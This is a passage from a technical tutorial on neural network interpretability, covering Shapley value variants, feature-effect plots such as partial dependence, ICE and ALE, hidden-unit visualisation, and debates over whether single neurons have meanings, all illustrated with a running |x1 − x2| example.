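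On the Boston housing data, restricting the shuffling made a large difference to the scores for a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms. The score for the share of land zoned for large lots fell from about 220 to 0.72. A score of 220 is implausible because the variance of the house prices is only 84. For a network with two layers of seven units, property tax and access to highways ranked highest under both methods, but ordinary shuffling gave highway access a score about 300% higher than restricted shuffling did.

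Restricted shuffling measures only what an input adds to the others, so such a drop does not prove that the original score was wrong. In the 10-input test, the correct restricted score is 0.03 for a correlated input and 0.17 for an independent input with the same coefficient. If a network calculates x1 + x2 and the two inputs are always equal, both have a restricted score of 0, although together they determine the output completely.

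Shuffling the two inputs as a group avoids both problems. Their values still match afterwards, so the shuffle creates no impossible records, and the group's score includes the information they share. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when one group of inputs is correlated, which supports scoring groups. Another option, which Hooker and Mentch recommend, is to remove the input and retrain the model. This shows whether a new network could work without the input, but not whether the existing one uses it.

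### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Computing Shapley values involves the same choice about how to replace absent inputs. Marginal Shapley values use replacements drawn from the data regardless of the present inputs, while conditional Shapley values use replacements drawn from cases that match the present inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the inputs are independent.

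Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages, but they assume that inputs are independent to make the calculation practical, which turns it into the marginal version. Analysts using a SHAP package should therefore check which version it calculates.

A network that returns x1 and ignores x2 illustrates the difference. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are evenly spread between 0 and 1. For the record (0.9, 0.9), the output is 0.9, which is 0.4 above the average of 0.5.

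| Version | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The marginal version credits only the input that the network uses, so it is better for checking whether a network uses a forbidden input. The conditional version gives half the credit to x2 because x2 is as informative as x1. This is misleading about which inputs the network uses, but useful to someone who wants to know which facts about a case predict the network's output.

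The main argument for the conditional version is that it avoids impossible inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues found a Boston house worth $8,800 that a regression had valued at $6,000. Property tax had a SHAP value of $448,000 for this house, because the calculation used combinations of inputs for which the regression predicted values as low as −$1 million. The total was still correct because large positive and negative scores cancelled out.

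Scores for single inputs can also miss these effects, as the running example shows. When x1 always equals x2, both versions give each input a score of 0 at (0.9, 0.9). But the marginal interaction is −0.82, because the network's output would change if only one input changed, while the conditional interaction is 0, because the inputs never change separately.

The conditional version still relies on statistical estimates that may be wrong. Chen and colleagues concluded that neither version is always the right choice. As a rule, the marginal version suits questions about what the network would do, and the conditional version suits questions about the records it will process.

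### The impossibility theorems

Raising an input that has a positive Shapley value may not raise the model's output, and changing an input whose Shapley value is zero may still affect the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a rich enough class of models, inferring these effects from Shapley values can be no better than guessing.

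The theorems apply to methods that satisfy both completeness, one of the axioms behind integrated gradients, and a form of linearity. This linearity requires that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score equals the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorems therefore apply to SHAP and integrated gradients, but not to the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME.

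The result covers questions about what happens to the output when one input changes within a chosen distance of the case and the others stay fixed. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to two tasks. In recourse, a user wants to know whether to raise or lower an input to get a higher output, as a loan applicant might. In detecting spurious features, the user wants to know whether the output responds at all to an input such as a watermark on an X-ray.

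Two functions of a single input show how the proof works. Let the case be x = 0.6 and the baseline 0:

- a(x) = x
- b(x) = the smaller of 3x and 1.2 − x

Both functions return 0 at the baseline and 0.6 at the case, so every complete method gives x a score of 0.6 for both. But near the case, a slight increase in x raises a and lowers b. The score depends on how the function changes between the baseline and the case, while the user is asking only about its behaviour near the case. The general proof shows that changing a model far from the case can bring the score to any desired value without affecting the model's behaviour near the case.

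When part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question and the class of models includes enough piecewise linear functions, any decision rule that uses only the score has a worst-case true positive rate no higher than its worst-case false positive rate, so its worst-case guarantee is no better than a coin flip's. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the condition on the class of models.

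The running example has a milder version of the problem. At (0.9, 0.2), with a baseline of (0, 0), x2 has a Shapley value of 0, but raising x2 by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that trained networks may be better behaved than the functions in the proof. They therefore tested small ReLU networks on five tabular datasets. They trained 10 networks for each dataset, picked 20 test cases, and varied each numerical input by up to 10% of its range to find the correct answers. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but also failed in many cases. The tests used common baselines (the average, the minimum and the training data), so a baseline chosen close to the case might have done better.

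Another reply is that Shapley values were never meant to answer these questions. They divide the difference between a prediction and a reference among the inputs, and the theorems do not show that they do this incorrectly. This is a fair defence of the definition, but people still use Shapley values to answer such questions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the outcome.

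The theorems also do not rule out explanation in general, although some summaries imply that they do. The methods concerned satisfy the properties stated in the theorem, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey, however, describe the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once.

The simplest way to answer a question about local behaviour is to run the network on nearby inputs. At (0.9, 0.2), two extra runs with x2 at 0.1 and 0.3 give outputs of 0.8 and 0.6, so raising x2 from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the output. For very small changes, the gradient is also reliable wherever it exists. Questions about several inputs at once need more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether changing 10 inputs by up to 5% can move the output by more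 than 1%. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the inputs do, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Inputs that no minimal rule needs

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that Shapley values can rank inputs in the wrong order. To judge the ranking, they look for minimal sets of inputs that, when fixed at their actual values, guarantee the predicted class whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that for some classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, irrelevant inputs have larger Shapley values than relevant ones, and that a relevant input can have a value of zero.

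One of their small classifiers returns 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x1 is 0 and x3 is 1. For the case (1, 0, 1) it returns 0. Fixing x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 guarantees this result, and no other minimal set of inputs does, so x3 is irrelevant. If all eight combinations of inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are −0.25 for x1, −0.375 for x2 and 0.125 for x3. Ranking the inputs by the size of their scores reasonably puts x3 last here, but its score is still half the size of x1's.

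That score still carries information, because learning that x3 = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.75 for someone who does not yet know x1 or x2. Shapley values average over such states of partial knowledge, whereas logical relevance depends only on what guarantees the result. The example therefore counts against using Shapley values to decide which inputs a rule must mention, but not against using them to measure average influence. Huang and Marques-Silva treat the logical standard as correct, but a reader who disagrees can accept their examples without accepting that the ranking is wrong.

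Huang and Marques-Silva's alternative lists all the minimal sets of inputs that guarantee the class, so that irrelevant inputs score zero. They concede that listing these sets is difficult for complex models. For a ReLU network, checking that a set guarantees a class is the same task as proving that a rule always holds, which Wurm showed to be coNP-complete. Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that redefining Shapley values to respect relevance would make them harder to calculate. For one class of logic circuits, fast algorithms exist for the ordinary values, but none can exist for the redefined ones unless P = NP. With ten yes-or-no inputs, however, 1,024 runs of the network are enough to find the exact Shapley values and every minimal set.

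## Plotting how the output depends on the inputs

A relevance score reduces an input's influence to one number, while a curve of the output against the input also shows where that influence rises, levels off or reverses. The common plots differ mainly in how they treat the other inputs, so the same input can produce a steep V in one plot and a flat line in another.

### Partial dependence

Partial dependence is the average output at each value of one input. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced it, and the H-statistic builds on it. The procedure is:

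1. Choose a grid of values for the input, for instance 50 values across its range.
2. Set the input to the first value in every record, leave the other inputs as they are, and run the network on all the records.
3. Average the outputs, then repeat step 2 for the next value.

For input j and N records, the curve is

F_j(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ),

where xᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for the other inputs of record i.

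For the running example, |x1 − x2|, with inputs independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the curve for x1 is x1² − x1 + 1/2. This is a shallow U that falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and rises back to 0.5. The output is 0 wherever the inputs are equal, but a reader might conclude from the curve that the output never drops below 0.25 and that x1 has little influence.

If x2 is always either 0 or 1, the U disappears as well. The output is x1 when x2 = 0 and 1 − x1 when x2 = 1, so the average is 0.5 at every x1 and the plot is a flat line.

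Friedman notes that partial dependence fully describes an input's influence if the function is a sum or product of two parts, one depending only on that input and the other only on the remaining inputs. For a product, the second part must also not average to zero. When x2 is 0 or 1, the running example equals 1/2 − 2(x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2). Apart from the constant, this is a product, but x2 − 1/2 averages to zero, so averaging over x2 removes the effect of x1.

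### Individual curves

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. An ICE plot has one curve per record, which shows how the output for that record would change if only the chosen input changed. A partial dependence plot shows only the average of these curves.

In the running example, each curve is a V that reaches 0 where x1 equals the record's x2. If x2 is always 0 or 1, the plot has only two distinct curves, a rising line and a falling line that cross in the middle.

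*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives the usual rule for reading such plots: parallel curves mean the input acts additively, while diverging or crossing curves mean it interacts with other inputs. It also warns that too many curves make a plot unreadable. For a classifier, it is better to plot the score before converting it to a probability, because the conversion brings parallel curves closer together near 0 and 1.

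Two variants make interactions easier to see. For centred curves, the analyst subtracts each curve's value at the lowest x1, so all the curves start at zero. In the running example, they end anywhere between −1 and 1. Derivative curves show the slope, which in the example is −1 up to the record's x2 and 1 after it. The standard deviation of the slopes is 0 at both ends of the range and 1 in the middle, where half the curves are falling and half are rising.

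Goldstein and colleagues applied the method to a network with three hidden units that predicts the quality of about 5,000 white wines from 11 chemical measurements. The partial dependence on pH was a rising line. The individual curves mostly rose for high-alcohol wines, but for many low-alcohol wines they fell and then rose again. A dot on each curve marked the wine's real pH, and the dots showed that there were no low-alcohol wines in the range where those curves rose again, so that part was extrapolation.

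They also tested whether the interaction exists in the data or only in the network. They retrained the network on 19 artificial datasets without interactions, created in the same way as for the H-statistic, and mixed the resulting plots with the real one. A viewer who guesses at random has a 5% chance of picking the real plot from the 20. For pH, the real plot was easy to confuse with another one, so the evidence for an interaction in the data was modest. The network's predictions depend on the interaction even if it doesn't exist in the data.

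### Lek's profile

Lek and colleagues published a similar method in ecology in 1996. *Conduct a sensitivity analysis of model responses in a neural network* describes varying one input from its minimum to its maximum while holding all the others at their minimum, then at their 20th percentile, and so on up to their maximum. For the running example, this gives six V-shaped curves with their points at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which are easier to read than hundreds of individual curves.

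With more inputs, holding all the others at the same percentile can hide an effect. Take the function x1·(x2 − x3), with all inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. At every percentile x2 equals x3, so all six curves for x1 are flat at 0, whereas the individual curves have slopes anywhere between −1 and 1. According to RDocumentation, an R implementation can also hold the other inputs at values based on clusters of records, which keeps the combinations closer to ones that occur in the data.

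### Accumulated local effects

All of these plots can run the network on combinations of inputs that never occur, as shuffling does. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to stay close to the data:

1. Divide the input's range into K intervals with about the same number of records in each.
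2. For each record, run the network with the input at the lower and upper ends of the record's interval, keep the other inputs unchanged, and subtract the first output from the second.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, and shift the whole curve so that it averages zero.

Before the shift, the curve is

ALE_j(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) ],

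where k runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v, i runs over the nₖ records in interval k, and zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the interval's ends.

With independent inputs, the ALE curve for the running example is x1² − x1 + 1/6, the same U as partial dependence but centred on zero. The two plots differ when the inputs are correlated. Suppose that x2 always lies within 0.05 of x1 and is equally likely to be above or below it. The output then has a slope of 1 in x1 for half of the records and −1 for the other half, so the ALE curve is flat. The average output of the records at each x1 is also flat. Partial dependence still pairs each x1 with every x2, so its curve remains a U between 0.25 and 0.5, although no record has an output above 0.05.

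| Plot for x1 | x1 = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual curve, x2 = 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Individual curve, x2 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Individual curve, x2 = 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Partial dependence, x2 from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Partial dependence, x2 either 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ALE, independent inputs | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
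| ALE, x2 close to x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ALE curve can be flat even when the network uses the input, as it does here, where every record has a slope of 1 or −1. The curve can also differ from the output on the data. If x2 is exactly 0.05 below x1 in every record, all the slopes are 1 and the ALE curve climbs by about 1 from end to end, while the output stays at 0.05. Each small step is correct for the records in its interval, but changing x1 across its whole range in any single record, with x2 fixed, would take that record outside the data.

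Apley tested both plots on networks with ten hidden units, trained on 200 records in which x1 and x2 were nearly equal. The true relation was x1 + x2² plus noise. Over 50 repetitions, the ALE curves were always close to the true line and parabola, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Apley compared the curves with the true relation, so the partial dependence curves may still have correctly described how those networks respond to unusual inputs, which matters if such inputs can occur after deployment.

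When inputs both interact and correlate, neither the partial dependence curve nor the ALE curve is clearly the main effect. For the product x1·x2, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ, the partial dependence curve for x1 is flat at 0, while the ALE curve is the parabola ρ(x1² − 1)/2. The paper omits the division by 2. Apley calls the choice between the curves largely academic, because with strong interactions a reader has to look at both inputs together.

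ALE also needs fewer model runs. It takes two per record, whereas partial dependence takes one per record for each grid value, or 25 times as many with 50 values. But each interval has to contain enough records. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared curves estimated from all 1,250 training records with curves estimated from a held-out fifth. For one input of an overfitted boosted-tree model, the variance rose from 0.09 to 0.11 for partial dependence and from 1.0 to 4.7 for ALE. With 250 records and about 100 intervals, each interval had only two or three records. They found little bias from reusing the training records and concluded that this is usually safe, but they did not test neural networks.

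### Two-input surfaces and slices

The partial dependence on two inputs is a surface, which an analyst can draw as a contour map or heatmap. In the running example, this surface is the network's complete output. Friedman recommends plotting influential inputs together when they interact in complex ways, because those surfaces are the most informative.

The ALE surface for a pair of inputs shows only their interaction, without the constant and the two main effects, which makes it harder to read. In the running example with independent inputs, the surface is −0.67 at (0, 0) and −0.17 at (0.5, 0.5), although the network returns 0 at both points.

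A slice holds the remaining inputs at chosen values instead of averaging over them. For a classifier, colouring each point of the slice by its predicted class shows the decision boundary, the line where the class changes. If the running example assigns class 1 to outputs above 0.5, the boundary is two lines parallel to the diagonal, with class 1 in two opposite corners of the square.

A third input can move or remove this boundary. Suppose the network returns |x1 − x2| + x3 and assigns class 1 above 1. At x3 = 0.5, the slice has the same two lines. At x3 = 0.9, it has only a narrow band of class 0 along the diagonal, and at x3 = 0 it has no boundary. With 10 inputs there are 45 pairs, and fixing each of the other eight inputs at one of three values gives 6,561 slices per pair, or about 295,000 in total.

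Averaged surfaces avoid this multiplication but can miss the interaction. For example, they are all flat for the three-way product x1·x2·x3 from the section on Sobol indices, where each input is −1 or 1.

### Regions with different curves

Regional effect plots are a compromise between one average curve and hundreds of individual ones. They divide the records into regions by simple conditions on the other inputs, such as "working day" or "x2 ≤ 0.5", and show an average curve for each region. REPID grows a separate tree of conditions for each input, while GADGET and GRANITE grow one tree for several inputs. At each split, these methods choose the condition that most reduces the spread of the individual curves around their average, ignoring differences in height.

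In the running example, splitting at x2 = 0.5 removes 75% of the spread, measured as variance. For low x2, the average curve dips from 0.25 to 0.125 and then climbs to 0.75. For high x2, the curve is the mirror image. Splitting x2 into four equal ranges removes 93% of the spread. No finite number of ranges removes all of it, because the point of the V moves continuously with x2.

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) handles such continuous interactions by modelling the slopes. For each interval of x1, it calculates the same differences as ALE, divides them by the interval's width to get slopes, and fits an additive model that predicts the slopes from the other inputs. If the curves for x2 are identical in every interval, the interaction is linear in x1 and a single curve describes it. If they differ only in scale, a single curve still gives the shape. Otherwise, SAILS adds the slopes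 back up and draws one curve per interval. The last case applies to the running example, because the slope jumps from 1 to −1 at x2 = x1, which is a different value of x2 in each interval.

In simulations with independent inputs and only pairwise interactions, SAILS identified every type correctly. Adding interactions among three inputs disrupted the test for a common shape, even for inputs outside the three-way term, and strong correlation sometimes made that test impossible to calculate. The simulations applied the method to the true formulas, so the results show what it can do with a perfect model.

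Regions can represent interactions among three or more inputs by combining conditions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents CALM, a model made entirely of such curves. CALM finds the regions using an accurate first model, which may be a neural network. But it fits the curves to the data, so it replaces the first model instead of explaining it. On hourly bicycle rentals, the typical error was 100 with one curve per input, 74 with one condition per curve, 62 with up to two, and 49 with up to six, compared with 39 for boosted trees. Each extra condition can double the number of curves, and according to the paper, eight curves are too many to read at a glance.

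The search for regions is greedy, so it can miss two conditions that help only when combined, as a greedy decision tree can. In the same three-way product, splitting on x1 or x2 alone leaves each region with half of its curves for x3 rising and half falling.

### How well people read the plots

The CALM paper tested 25 people, about half of whom rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning. They answered questions about how the hour affects bicycle rentals, using either regional curves or a main curve with heatmaps for pairs of inputs. They were right 54% of the time with the regional curves and 34% with the heatmaps. Experts did no better than others with the heatmaps. However, these percentages come from two questions, and everyone saw the regional curves first and had a warm-up only for those.

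People also draw conclusions that a plot cannot support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a three-layer network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants generally understood what each explanation showed, but some treated features of the individual curves as evidence of how important an input was. This is a mistake because the curves show what would happen if an input changed, whereas Shapley values divide up the current output. In the running example, at (0.9, 0.2), the curve for x2 spans 0.9 and the curve for x1 spans 0.8, but with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley value is 0 for x2 and 0.7 for x1.

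Giving the participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct such mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first tells users why they cannot use the plot to answer their question, then gives them an explanation they can use. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions about individual curves.

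Displays of higher-order interactions are difficult even for specialists. *FINCH* (2025) tested a tool that adds inputs to a local plot one at a time. The participants all had extensive experience in machine learning and learned to use the basic curves, but all struggled with the display of interaction effects.

### Choosing a plot

A good first plot for an influential input shows centred individual curves for 50 to 100 records, with the partial dependence curve on top and a dot at each record's actual value. If the individual curves are nearly parallel, the partial dependence curve is enough. If they are not, colouring them by the input with the highest H-statistic often shows what separates them. When the behaviour changes at a threshold or between categories, a few regional curves are easier to read than a heatmap. A surface or SAILS suits an interaction that changes gradually.

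When the dots cover only a small part of each curve, the inputs are probably correlated, and ALE better summarises how the network behaves on its usual data. Partial dependence and individual curves can still show how it would respond to unusual combinations of inputs. For a decision about a particular case, that case's individual curves and a slice through its actual values show exactly how the output changes when the other inputs stay fixed, however many inputs interact.

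## Looking at the hidden units

The plots so far show only inputs and outputs, so two networks with different hidden units can produce identical plots. To see how a network arrives at its output, an analyst has to look at its hidden units.

### Neural interpretation diagrams

A neural interpretation diagram shows each unit as a circle and each weight as a line. The line's width shows the size of the weight and its colour shows the sign, usually black for positive and grey for negative. Özesmi and Özesmi introduced the diagram in ecology in 1999, and the R package that Beck describes in *NeuralNetTools* (2018) draws it automatically. Each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output has two lines. When the hidden unit is on, raising the input raises the output along that path if the lines have the same colour and lowers it if they differ.

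The diagram of the running example, |x1 − x2|, has six lines of equal width. One black line and one grey line leave x1, and both hidden units have a black line to the output. The diagram therefore shows that x1 can either raise or lower the output, which Olden's score of 0 doesn't show. But it doesn't show that the two hidden units are never on together. With linear hidden units, a network with the same diagram would always output 0.

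The line widths can also mislead, because the same function can be drawn with thicker lines into a ReLU unit and thinner lines out of it. Rescaling every unit before drawing, so that its largest incoming weight is 1 or −1, removes this problem.

A diagram of a large network has too many lines to read. With 10 inputs and one output, a network with one layer of five hidden units has 55 lines, while one with two layers of 100 has 11,100 lines and 100,000 paths from the inputs to the output. Hiding the thin lines, which show small weights, makes the diagram clearer, but many small weights can add up to more than a single large one.

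### Maps of hidden activity

A heat map of hidden activity has one row per record and one column per hidden unit, with brighter colours for higher activity. It shows which units are on for which records, which the diagram does not. If the analyst sorts the records of the running example by x1 − x2, the column for h1 is dark in one half of the map and the column for h2 in the other.

Another option is to plot each record's hidden activity as a point. The running example has only two hidden units, so this takes no further processing. All the points lie on the two axes, because at least one unit is always off. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) land at the origin, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) land on different axes, each at a distance of 1 from it. A single straight line can now separate the two XOR classes, which was impossible with the original inputs.

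Larger layers need a method that reduces the points to two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance. These may not be the directions that matter to the output. In the running example, with independent and evenly spread inputs, the first direction is h1 − h2, with 75% of the variance, and the second is h1 + h2, with 25%. The output is exactly h1 + h2, so keeping only the first direction would discard the one that the output layer uses.

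t-SNE is a nonlinear alternative. As *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) explains, it matches probabilities for pairs of points. For each pair, it calculates a probability p that is high if the points are close together in the hidden layer, and a probability q that is high if they are close in the picture. It then moves the points in the picture to minimise

Σ pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

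Placing two close neighbours far apart raises this sum a lot. Moving two distant clusters even further apart hardly changes it. UMAP, a newer method, works from a graph of each point's nearest neighbours and has a similar weakness. In both kinds of picture:

- The gap between two clusters is not a reliable measure of how different they are.
- The size of a cluster is not a reliable measure of how much its members vary, because t-SNE uses a narrower neighbourhood where points are dense.
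- Positions are not comparable between separate runs, so comparing two layers requires a version of the method that aligns the pictures.

Even exact distances in the hidden layer do not measure differences in output. In the running example, the inputs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) are 0.99 apart in the hidden layer, but both have an output of 0.7.

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested what such pictures can show. They trained multilayer networks with four hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, along with convolutional networks, on three sets of small images. For each network, they used t-SNE to plot the hidden activity for 2,000 test images. They measured class separation by the neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a point's six nearest neighbours in the picture that belong to its own class, averaged over all points.

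For handwritten digits, the neighbourhood hit was 89% for the raw images and 84% for the last hidden layer of an untrained network with random weights. Well-separated clusters therefore do not show that a network has learned anything. Training did make the separation much clearer, and many of the points that remained among another class were images the network misclassified. A picture of hidden activity should always be shown with matching pictures for the raw inputs and for an untrained network.

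Rauber and colleagues also followed the points during training. In the resulting picture, the digits fan out from an unstructured centre into separate classes, but the 4s separate less well. Utrecht University, which shows the picture on its website, recommends training with more 4s. Checking the accuracy for each class would be a simpler and more direct way to decide whether to do that.

Numerical checks can show how much a picture distorts the data. *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024) reports trustworthiness, which measures how well the picture preserves each point's neighbourhood. It also uses the silhouette score, which is (b − a)/max(a, b) for each point. Here a is the average distance to other points in the same class, and b is the average distance to points in the nearest other class. A high silhouette score with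 low trustworthiness would suggest that the projection created some of the separation between classes.

### Activation maximisation

Instead of plotting real records, an analyst can search for the input that activates a unit most strongly. Rauber and colleagues credit Erhan and colleagues with this approach. For unit j with activity aⱼ(x), the search looks for the input that maximises

aⱼ(x) − λ·R(x),

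where R is a penalty for unrealistic inputs and λ is its weight. The search starts from some input, calculates the gradient of this expression, takes a small step in that direction and repeats, keeping every input within its allowed range.

In the running example, the output has two maxima, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without a penalty, a search from (0.6, 0.5) ends at (1, 0), and one from (0.5, 0.6) ends at (0, 1). Either result alone would suggest that the network responds to one particular input being high and the other low. If the search starts on the diagonal, most software returns a gradient of 0, so the search stays at its starting point, where the output is lowest.

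Running the search from many starting points helps, but the number of maxima can grow quickly. A network with 10 inputs that adds up five such differences, |x1 − x2| + |x3 − x4| and so on, has 32 equally good maxima. Maximising each of its hidden units separately takes only 10 searches.

A ReLU unit that is off at the starting point has a gradient of 0, so it is better to maximise its weighted sum before the activation function. A unit in the first hidden layer needs no search. Without a penalty, its weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its highest value and every input with a negative weight is at its lowest.

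The penalty also affects which input the search returns. If R is the sum of the squared inputs and λ is 1, the maximum at (1, 0) moves to (0.5, 0). Yosinski and colleagues found that suitable penalties produce more recognisable images. On tabular data, an unpenalised search may return an 18-year-old with 40 years of work experience, so listing the real records that activate the unit most is often more useful.

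### Whether single units have meanings

Each hidden unit in the running example has a clear meaning, since it measures how far one input exceeds the other. The standard view has been that units in large networks lack such clear meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes many units as polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known case is a unit in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units has to spread each concept over several units.

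Two groups challenged this view in late 2026. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the original evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that the cat and car unit detects a V shape common to both. The running example is similarly ambiguous. Its output is high at the opposite points (1, 0) and (0, 1), but "the inputs differ" describes both.

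Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each unit's positive and negative activity as separate cases. He estimated, as a preliminary figure, that about 90% of cases had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as one function. In image networks that differed 300-fold in size, the smaller ones had units for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than units that mixed unrelated concepts.

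*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examined what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" for two unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result is compatible with the older finding that many units respond to unrelated inputs, because it concerns what units add to the output rather than what activates them.

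Related work supports parts of the new view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that describing a model's computation requires no more units than features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate mixed concepts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in one language model to zero and found that its loss rose by only 2.9%. They concluded that most units have a single dominant function, but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

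That model may be a favourable case. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word or word fragment rose about 20-fold. *Media Monitor* also cites two critics of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

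Cammarata's figures for Qwen and those of Shone and Dunlap come from the fully connected layers in language models. These layers have thousands of units and are trained on huge amounts of text, so the percentages may not apply to a network with 20 units trained on a table of loan records. Small networks can still mix functions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 hidden units to calculate xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs. The network used several units for each function and each unit for several functions, so it did better than a network with one unit for each of the first 50 functions and none for the rest. The 100 inputs were unrelated, so there were no broader concepts for the units to represent. Columns in a real table are often related, which may make mixing less common.

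Shone and Dunlap's method is easier to apply to other networks than their percentages are. An analyst can switch off each hidden unit of a small network in turn and note how the output changes for every record. A unit that responds to a strange mixture of records may turn out to have one simple effect on the output. But Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many units to make a language model get a fact wrong, so a small change in output after switching off one unit does not prove that the unit is irrelevant.

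### Bilinear layers

A different approach is to choose hidden units whose combined effect is easy to calculate from the weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replace the ordinary activation function with a product. Each hidden unit calculates two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them:

hₐ = (Σᵢ wₐᵢxᵢ) · (Σⱼ vₐⱼxⱼ).

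The whole layer then reduces to a short formula:

1. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of inputs, wₐᵢvₐⱼ·xᵢxⱼ.
2. An output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so adding up their terms gives a single matrix Q with output = Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.
3. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, replacing qᵢⱼ and qⱼᵢ with their average changes nothing and makes Q symmetric.
4. Every symmetric matrix has a set of eigenvectors eₖ at right angles to each other, with real eigenvalues λₖ. In terms of these, the output is Σₖ λₖ(eₖ·x)².

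Each eigenvector is a pattern of inputs, and its eigenvalue shows how strongly and in which direction a match with that pattern changes the output. The patterns don't interact, so their contributions add up. If the layer has biases, adding a constant input of 1 includes them in the same formula.

A bilinear layer cannot reproduce |x1 − x2| exactly, but a single bilinear unit whose weighted sums are both x1 − x2 computes (x1 − x2)², which has the same outputs at the four corners. Its matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so the interaction, −2·x1x2, can be read from the weights. At (0.9, 0.2), the terms are 0.81 for x1, 0.04 for x2 and −0.36 for the pair, which sum to 0.49. The three terms match the functional ANOVA terms for a baseline of (0, 0).

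The only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is (0.71, −0.71), and its eigenvalue is 2. Its dot products with (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0.71 and −0.71, which are equal once squared. One eigenvector therefore describes both maxima, while activation maximisation finds them one at a time. Pearce and colleagues call this behaviour XOR-like.

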